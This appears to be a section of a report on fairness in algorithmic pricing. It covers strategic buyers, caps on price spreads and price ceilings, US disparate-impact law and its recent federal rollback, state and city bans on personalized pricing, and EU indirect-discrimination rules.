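Group-aware pricing gives some customers a reason to lie about their group. Under the parity prices in the two-zip example, a group B customer would save $24 in zip 1 or $14 in zip 2 by claiming to be in group A. If nothing deterred them from lying, all group B customers would do so. Their average price would fall to about $62 while group A's stayed at $79, leaving a $17 gap, close to the $20 gap the rule was supposed to remove.

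Liu and Sun (2025), in *Fairness-aware Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers*, model customers who can hide their group at a fixed cost. Each customer uses published data to estimate what someone in the other group with the same covariates would pay, and lies about their group if the estimated saving exceeds the cost. The seller can prevent this by keeping the price difference between groups below that cost, with a margin because customers' estimates are imprecise.

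That limit applies to customers with the same covariates, so it can conflict with equal average prices across groups. If pretending costs $10, the seller in the example can't charge group B more than $10 above group A in either zip code. To equalize the groups' average prices, it would also have to narrow the difference between the zip codes from $40 to $20 or less.

The seller also has to learn each group's demand from customers who may be lying. Liu and Sun start with a period of random prices that don't depend on the group, so nobody gains from lying. They prove that, if customers estimate the price difference accurately, the revenue lost compared with a fully informed seller grows only with the square root of the number of customers. If the seller ignores how customers learn about prices, the loss can grow in proportion to that number. In a test using US mortgage data, their method reduced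 the loss by 31% on average compared with a benchmark.

Some evidence suggests that people disguise their group. Liu and Sun mention minority homeowners who had white friends stand in for them when an appraiser visited, and then received much higher valuations. They also cite a study in which measured mortgage gaps for minority borrowers were 11–14% larger when the lender identified the borrower's race than when the borrower reported it. They take this as a sign of misreporting, though lenders' mistakes could also contribute.

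The model fits mortgages better than retail, because US lenders must publish data that would let borrowers compare what different groups pay. Most shoppers have no such data, so they may not know whether lying would help them.

### Capping the spread of prices

A limit on the difference between a seller's highest and lowest prices requires no group data. In the two-zip example, the price gap between the groups is half the difference between the two prices, so a limit of $20 keeps the gap to $10 or less. The seller would charge $87.50 and $67.50, the same prices it would charge under a rule to halve the gap.

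*Regulatory Instruments for Fair Personalized Pricing* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) analyzes such limits for a seller that knows the most each customer will pay. Under a limit, the seller chooses a lowest and a highest price. Customers whose willingness to pay lies between the two pay that amount, those above the range pay the highest price, and those below it don't buy. The table shows the results when willingness to pay is spread evenly between $0 and $200 and sales cost the seller nothing.

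| Largest allowed difference | Range of prices | Share who buy | Revenue per customer | Surplus per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $0 to $200 | 100% | $100 | $0 |
| $40 | $80 to $120 | 60% | $68 | $16 |
| None (one price) | $100 | 50% | $50 | $25 |

A tighter limit benefits customers who would pay a lot but prices out those who would pay little. For common demand curves, Xu and colleagues prove that customers gain in total, though by less than the seller loses. They find the same pattern using demand estimates for cola, cake, vaccines and car loans.

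They also study a limit on the ratio between the highest and lowest markups over cost. For the same total benefit to customers, limiting the difference between those markups costs the seller no more than limiting their ratio. But a regulator could apply one ratio to many products, while a $20 limit on the difference would be loose for a razor and strict for a laptop.

The finding that customers gain depends partly on an extreme starting point, in which the seller takes the entire surplus. ZipRecruiter was far from able to do this, because its model was only slightly better than guessing at identifying individual buyers. In the two-zip example, where the seller knows only the zip code, a $20 limit raises total consumer surplus by 8% but lowers group B's by 3%.

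A seller can also limit price differences in proportion to how differently customers value the product, as in *Utility Fairness in Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Demand Learning* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2023). This prevents large price differences between similar customers without using group data. But it makes demand harder to learn, because prices follow customers' valuations so closely that the seller struggles to separate their effects. Over a million customers, the revenue lost while learning is on the order of 10,000 units, compared with 1,000 in ordinary pricing problems.

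Limiting the spread raises low prices as well as reducing high ones, but a price ceiling only reduces high ones. If the seller in the two-zip example could charge at most $80, it would charge $80 in zip 1 and still charge $60 in zip 2. The gap would fall to $10, as it does with a $20 limit on the spread. The seller would lose 2.5% of its revenue, compared with 1.6% under the spread limit, but no customer would pay more than before.

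A ceiling can even help a seller that has misjudged demand. If the seller mistakenly charged $110 in zip 1, a ceiling of $100 would raise both its revenue and its customers' surplus. In the vaccine data, Elmachtoub and colleagues tested a strict ceiling, the lowest price the unrestricted model would have set for anyone in its training data. Applied directly to prices, this ceiling reduced profit by 5% and raised consumer surplus by 33%. The right level depends on costs and demand, and a ceiling below the cost of serving some customers would give the seller a reason to stop serving them.

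## What the law says when no protected attribute is used

In the United States, a price set by zip code can be lawful for tutoring but open to challenge for a mortgage, even if the gap between racial groups is the same. Anti-discrimination law differs by market, and only some of it covers unintended effects. Newer laws restrict the use of personal data in pricing, regardless of which group pays more.

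### How the two kinds of claim apply to a price

Suppose group A in the two-zip example, where prices are $100 and $60, is a racial minority. Its members face prices that average $20 more than group B's. A claim of disparate treatment would probably fail, because the seller doesn't use anyone's race. It could succeed if the seller had charged more in zip 1 because of its residents' race. A profit motive would not excuse that. Gillis's *“Price Discrimination” Discrimination* (2025) explains that a lender commits disparate treatment if it uses race to estimate what borrowers will pay, even if it only wants to earn more.

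A demand model that reconstructs race from dozens of other variables is harder to classify, because nobody decided to use race but the prices may be nearly the same as if someone had.

A claim of disparate impact usually has three steps. The customer first shows that a practice led to worse outcomes for a protected group. The average prices of $92 and $72 might be enough to show this. The seller must then show a business justification. If it does, the customer can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose.

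The seller would cite profit as its justification, since zip-code prices bring in $12,500 more than a single price. If a court accepted this, the customer could reply that prices of $87.50 and $67.50 would halve the gap and cost the seller only 1.6% of its revenue. The court would then have to decide whether an alternative that earns slightly less still serves the seller's purpose.

### Ordinary goods and services

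No federal law gives shoppers a general right to challenge prices because of their unequal effects, so for most retail purchases, a customer's challenge would fail before reaching this argument.

Section 1981, an 1866 civil-rights law, gives people of all races the same right to make contracts, including purchases. But the Supreme Court held in *General Building Contractors v. Pennsylvania* (1982) that it prohibits only intentional discrimination. Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers hotels, restaurants, theaters and similar businesses, but not most shops, and it does not prohibit sex discrimination. The Supreme Court has never decided whether Title II allows disparate-impact claims.

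State laws can be broader. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act applies to businesses of every kind and covers race and sex. However, the state's supreme court held in *Harris v. Capital Growth Investors* (1991) that the Act generally requires intentional discrimination too.

The Princeton Review's customers would therefore have had little basis for a disparate-impact claim under federal law, even though Asians were more often quoted a higher price. A customer who paid more because they were poor would have had even less basis for a claim.

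### Credit and housing

Two federal statutes give borrowers and tenants more protection. The Fair Housing Act covers the sale, rental and financing of homes, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers all kinds of credit. Neither uses the term "disparate impact". In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. The Court has not decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does too, though lower courts have allowed such claims.

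In these markets, the outcome may depend on whether extra profit counts as a business justification. If it does, a lender can defend charging some borrowers more on the grounds that they are willing to pay more, but that defense fails if only differences in risk or cost count.

Gillis finds that regulators have avoided settling whether profitability is a valid defense. A 1994 joint statement by federal agencies listed cost and profitability as potentially relevant factors. A 2020 rule from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) mentioned profit explicitly, but a court blocked it before it took effect. When HUD reinstated its earlier rule in 2023, it said that profitability could be relevant but declined to make it an automatic defense.

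Court decisions provide little more guidance. In *Miller v. Countrywide Bank* (2008), a federal court in Massachusetts was hostile to the argument that market forces explained racial differences in mortgage prices. But it seems to have objected mainly to how subjectively loan staff had set the prices. Lenders have settled most other cases. In 2017, the legal scholar Alex Gano wrote that no court had decided a fair-lending impact case on its merits.

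Many of the settlements concern car loans. A lender calculates a base rate from the borrower's risk, then lets the dealer add a markup and keep part of the extra interest. In 2013, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found that Black borrowers at Ally Financial paid 0.29 percentage points more than white borrowers with similar base rates, and Hispanic borrowers paid 0.20 percentage points more. It concluded that no legitimate business need justified Ally's markup policy.

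Gillis shows that there are two ways to read such cases. Regulators may have thought that only risk can justify a racial gap in prices, which would rule out pricing by willingness to pay. Or they may have suspected that dealers were using race to set prices. In a 2020 complaint against the dealer Liberty Chevrolet, for instance, the FTC alleged that sales staff had been told to charge Black and Hispanic customers more.

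The settlements don't resolve this. One required the dealer group Passport to charge every customer the same markup or no markup. Another let Napleton, also a dealer group, charge less to customers who brought a better offer from a competitor, as long as it kept a written record. Charging less to people who shop around is a form of price discrimination, so the second settlement suggests that some pricing by willingness to pay is acceptable.

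The difference matters more as lenders automate their pricing. Using an algorithm without access to race would remove the suspicion that a salesperson had considered race, but it would not help a lender if only risk can justify a gap. Automation may also make lenders easier to sue, because an algorithm that prices every loan is a uniform policy. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a class action over promotions because Wal-Mart had left the decisions to local managers, so there was no uniform policy to challenge.

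### Gillis's objection to an all-or-nothing rule

People who want to limit how companies can justify a disparity argue that nearly every pricing policy aims at profit, so if profit counted as a defense, the law would catch only hidden intent. The legal scholar Ian Ayres argues that courts should not let companies defend a disparity with profits that come from market power. The argument for accepting profit as a defense is that raising profits is a normal business aim and that regulators' guidance mentions profitability.

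Gillis objects to both positions because neither considers how much harm a policy does. Under the narrow position, a lender that prices by willingness to pay would break the law even if minority borrowers paid only 1 basis point more. Under the broad position, a gap of 100 basis points would be legal even if the policy barely raised the lender's profits. Pricing by risk has the same problem. If a new algorithm predicts default slightly better but leads the lender to charge women much more, the small gain in accuracy can justify the whole gap.

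This somewhat overstates how rigid the law is. As Gillis acknowledges, the search for a less discriminatory alternative discourages unnecessarily large gaps between groups, and courts and regulators probably weigh harms and benefits in practice.

Gillis proposes making liability depend on how large the price gap between groups is and how legitimate the pricing strategy is. A discount for borrowers who bring a competing offer might be easier to justify than a surcharge for those who seem confused, because the discount encourages people to compare lenders. Regulators could apply this test through their existing powers against unfair, deceptive or abusive practices.

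Lenders would find it harder to know in advance which prices were legal. Gillis replies that they already have to monitor their prices for disparities. The FTC's powers over unfair practices have the practical advantage of covering ordinary goods. But the agency would have to be willing to use them against unequal effects, and federal policy has moved away from doing so.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

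On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order directed agencies to review their rules, but it could not change the statutes or overturn the Supreme Court's decisions.

The Justice Department acted first, on December 10, 2025, when it removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organizations that receive federal money. The change has little effect on ordinary retail prices. Private plaintiffs had been unable to bring disparate-impact claims under Title VI since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001).

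In January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed removing its disparate-impact rule for housing and leaving the matter to the courts. The removal was still only a proposal in August, when HUD (2026) proposed similar changes to its Title VI rules. In the January proposal, HUD wrote that removing the housing rule would not affect anyone's rights or obligations. Borrowers and tenants could still sue under *Inclusive Communities*, but no official rule would set out each side's burden of proof.

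The CFPB went further in its final rule of April 22, 2026, removing the "effects test" from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and stating that the Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability (*12 CFR Part 1002*). The rule took effect on July 21, according to the GAO's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026).

Courts may disagree with the CFPB. HUD notes that since *Loper Bright* (2024), courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute. That weakens the CFPB's new interpretation as much as its old one. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn parts of the rule (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such suit (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair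 Lending Rules*).

A mortgage lender that prices by zip code still risks a disparate impact claim under the Fair Housing Act. For a car lender, a federal rule supports a defense against such a claim, at least until the courts decide. Both lenders may also be subject to state law. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states that have their own strict rules.

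### Whether correcting a gap is itself discrimination

A seller that uses race to close a price gap would probably commit disparate treatment. Under the group-aware parity prices in the earlier example, a group B customer in zip 1 pays $24 more than a group A neighbor. Good intentions would be a weak defense, because the seller sets the price directly by group. This problem arises in retail as well as lending, because Section 1981 covers intentional race discrimination in contracts.

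Federal agencies have also become less tolerant of programs that use race to help disadvantaged groups. The CFPB rule bars lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special purpose credit programs, which serve people who might otherwise struggle to get credit.

HUD argues that the threat of disparate impact claims pushes organizations to use race to even out their results, so that the law seems both to require and to forbid the same conduct. This conflict is real when a seller uses group membership to correct its prices, but a seller can instead charge one price or limit the difference between its highest and lowest prices. These options require no group data and treat neighbors alike.

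The law is less clear about methods that use group data without setting different prices by group. Pope and Sydnor's method uses group data only to fit the model, and the blind version of price parity uses it to adjust prices by area. Everyone in an area pays the same price, but a challenger could argue that the seller chose that price because of the area's racial makeup. A company that uses group data only to test its prices is probably on safer legal ground.

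### Laws on personal data in pricing

Lawmakers have recently tried a different approach, restricting the use of personal data in pricing or requiring that it be disclosed. This approach doesn't require anyone to prove a gap between groups. *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (Lent, Bershteyn and colleagues, 2026), a summary from the law firm Skadden, reports that more than 50 such bills were pending in 26 states in August 2026. The table shows the main measures.

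| Measure | Who and what it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FTC draft statement | Businesses whose customers don't expect personalized prices; disclosure | Proposed August 19, 2026 |
| New York State disclosure law | Companies whose algorithms set prices from personal data; disclosure | In effect since November 2025 |
| Maryland | Food retailers and delivery services; ban on using personal data to charge more for food | In effect since October 1, 2026 |
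| Connecticut | Retailers and delivery services; ban. Other businesses; disclosure | Takes effect July 1, 2027 |
| New Jersey | Groceries and other food; ban, which consumers can enforce in court | Takes effect August 1, 2027 |
| New York State ban | Companies in general; ban on using personal data to charge different prices | Passed June 2026, unsigned in mid-November |
| Seattle | Grocers, in the version proposed in August; ban | Signed October 2026 |
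| New York City | Any business; ban, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation | Passed November 12, 2026, awaiting the mayor's signature on December 4 |

New York State's ban, the One Fair Price Act, could still change. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, reports that advocates fear Governor Kathy Hochul will sign the act but use an unusual state procedure to weaken its wording.

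The FTC can't ban personalized pricing outright, so it relies on disclosure. Under the FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), the practice is likely to be unfair or deceptive if customers reasonably expect everyone to get the same price and the seller doesn't tell them otherwise. The seller should disclose that the price is personalized, the basis for the personalization and the types of data used. Calling a price "specially selected" would not be enough.

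The agency's examples include a grocer that charges a household more for milk because it knows several children live there, and a ride-hailing company that charges a customer more because the customer has no competing apps and so lacks alternatives.

The statement would not bind the FTC or anyone else, and the agency would still have to prove a violation in each case. The FTC accepted comments until September 25, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026). The agency has also resumed gathering evidence. In October, it ordered nine companies, including Uber, DoorDash, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay, Smalley reports.

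### Testing the rules on a price set by zip code

Whether these measures apply to a zip-code price depends partly on how the seller learns the zip code. If a chain charges $100 in its zip 1 store and $60 in its zip 2 store, the $20 gap between the groups remains, but the chain uses no data about any particular customer. The FTC draft would allow this without disclosure, because it compares a customer's price with what others pay "at the same place and time". Laws that ban the use of customers' personal data would probably not apply either.

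A website that asks for the customer's zip code is a harder case. The FTC draft says that shoppers expect the same price as anyone else viewing a listing, which suggests that the site should disclose what it does. But the draft also says that prices may vary with regional "market conditions", a phrase close to the Princeton Review's explanation of its prices. In one example, the draft treats location as personal data when a website charges more because a shopper is inside the retailer's store or parking lot. Such a precise location reveals much more about an individual than a zip code does.

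New York State's disclosure law defines personal data as data that someone could reasonably link to a particular consumer or device. A zip code shared by thousands of people doesn't identify anyone by itself, but it becomes part of a customer's data when the customer enters it with an order. The website's price is therefore more likely to fall under the law than the store's.

The New York City bill covers prices set at least partly by an algorithm that uses personal data to charge customers differently, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026). The NYC Food Policy Center's *New York Takes On Surveillance and Dynamic Pricing* says the bill as introduced targeted data including a shopper's location. The bill would probably cover a website that feeds each customer's address into a demand model. A manager who writes a short list of regional prices by hand might not be using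 an algorithm, even if the prices were the same.

The Maryland and Seattle measures raise the same question about what counts as personal data. GeekWire described Seattle's proposed ordinance as a ban on varying prices for individual consumers, which seems a poor fit for a price that a whole neighborhood pays. Both measures cover only food, so neither would have applied to the Princeton Review.

### What the exceptions let through

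The FTC draft treats price differences caused by local supply and demand as something customers expect, such as ride-hailing fares that differ between neighborhoods. This exception would cover much of the pattern that Pandey and Caliskan found in Chicago, if supply and demand caused it. The exception makes sense for a rule about personal data, but a price gap between groups can be just as large when it comes from local conditions.

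The draft also treats insurance and credit as products whose prices must vary by individual to reflect risk. That reason doesn't cover Allstate's plan in Maryland, which depended partly on how customers would react to a price increase, and that is not a measure of risk. Existing law in these markets relies largely on notices. For example, a lender that charges someone more because of a credit report has to tell them so, which gives them a chance to correct mistakes. The notice doesn't help a borrower whose report is accurate but who has few other offers.

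Discounts may be the largest exception. Smalley reports that the New York City bill allows "bona fide" discounts, which the council says include loyalty programs and offers for students and veterans. Suppose the seller sets a list price of $100 everywhere and sends residents of zip 2 a $40 coupon. Customers pay the same prices as before. How the city enforces the law will determine whether the coupon counts as a bona fide discount or a banned price. Maryland's ban on using data to set higher prices has a similar problem, because a seller could raise its standard price and use data to offer discounts.

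The FTC draft does not address proxies for protected attributes or whether one group pays more than another. Summaries of the state and city measures likewise describe limits on the data a seller uses, not on the resulting prices. A seller could therefore comply with a data rule and still have a racial price gap. It could also break such a rule by charging customers different prices, even if the average price were the same for every group.

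Data rules can still reduce gaps indirectly by removing some of the information that reveals a customer's group. They may also remove most of the profit from personalization. In a 2020 study cited by Gillis, the economist Benjamin Shiller estimated that pricing by browsing history could raise a seller's profits by 14.55%, compared with 0.3% for demographic data alone. A rule that banned browsing data but allowed prices to vary by area would have left that seller with little to gain from charging customers differently. This may not hold for products whose buyers have very different alternatives depending on the area.

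Disclosure changes prices only if customers respond to it. The FTC suggests that informed customers could hide their data, shop elsewhere or decide not to buy. People who pay more because they lack alternatives are the least able to do these things. In the earlier example, a notice would not have helped a poor customer who faced a $40 trip to the rival shop. The agency leaves open whether some personalized prices might be unfair even when the seller fully discloses them.

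### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

EU law covers unequal effects in ordinary retail, unlike US federal law. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 and a 2004 directive on sex discrimination apply to goods and services. Both prohibit indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is allowed only if it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. EU law has no equivalent general rule for income, or for age or religion in the sale of goods.

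The Court of Justice has applied the racial directive to treatment by neighborhood. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had placed meters in a mostly Roma district six or seven meters above the ground, too high for customers to read easily. Meters in other districts were at a normal height. The court held that this could be discrimination, and that a shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma could also complain. The case was not about prices, but it shows that a company can't avoid the directive by treating everyone in an area alike.

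If group A in the two-zip example were an ethnic minority, its members could point out that 80% of them face the $100 price, compared with 30% of group B. The seller would then have to justify its prices, which again raises the question of whether a profit motive can be an objective justification. Gillis cites work by the legal scholar Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius that finds this unclear. European customers therefore have a claim that American shoppers mostly lack, though it might not succeed.

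Since May 2022, EU law has also required online sellers to tell consumers when they have used automated decision-making to personalize a price. Unlike the FTC draft, it doesn't require sellers to explain the basis for the price or the data behind it. The duty doesn't apply to dynamic pricing that responds only to market demand. A customer who learns that a price is personalized still can't tell whether their group pays more, so proving indirect discrimination would require price data from many customers.

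### The dispute over bans

Industry groups argue that bans would end discounts that help people afford what they need. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, told the New York City Council that the bill's definition would cover everyday personalized discounts. The Partnership for New York City (2026), a business group, said that the city and state bills differ on definitions and permitted discounts. It predicted that companies facing both would drop all data-based pricing programs, leaving customers with fewer discounts and less competition.

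The ZipRecruiter and vaccine studies suggest that personalized prices can help customers who are willing to pay less, so a ban could hurt poorer buyers. But where those buyers live farther from competing sellers, a ban could lower their prices.

Some of the industry's arguments are hard to reconcile. At a Seattle hearing in August 2026, a representative of the city's chamber of commerce said that local retailers do not engage in surveillance pricing, while grocery representatives warned that the ordinance would threaten coupons and loyalty programs (KNKX, 2026). If retailers don't personalize prices, a narrow ban would cost them little, so both statements can be true only if the ordinance covers much more than surveillance pricing.

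Supporters of bans reply that lawmakers can protect ordinary discounts, as the New York City bill tries to do. They also object to the practice itself. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, told the council that using people's personal information to set prices is unfair. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that shoppers have traditionally benefited from anonymity when sellers set prices. On this view, a ban is worthwhile even if some customers lose a discount.

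The exception for discounts addresses only part of the industry's case. It should preserve offers with published conditions, such as a student discount, but may not cover a coupon sent privately to people the seller estimates are willing to pay less. A seller that wants to reach poorer buyers could instead publish a discount for people who receive public benefits. It would depend on income rather than estimated willingness to pay, so it would also reach poor customers who have nowhere else to shop. But a seller trying to maximize profit has no reason to offer those customers a lower price.
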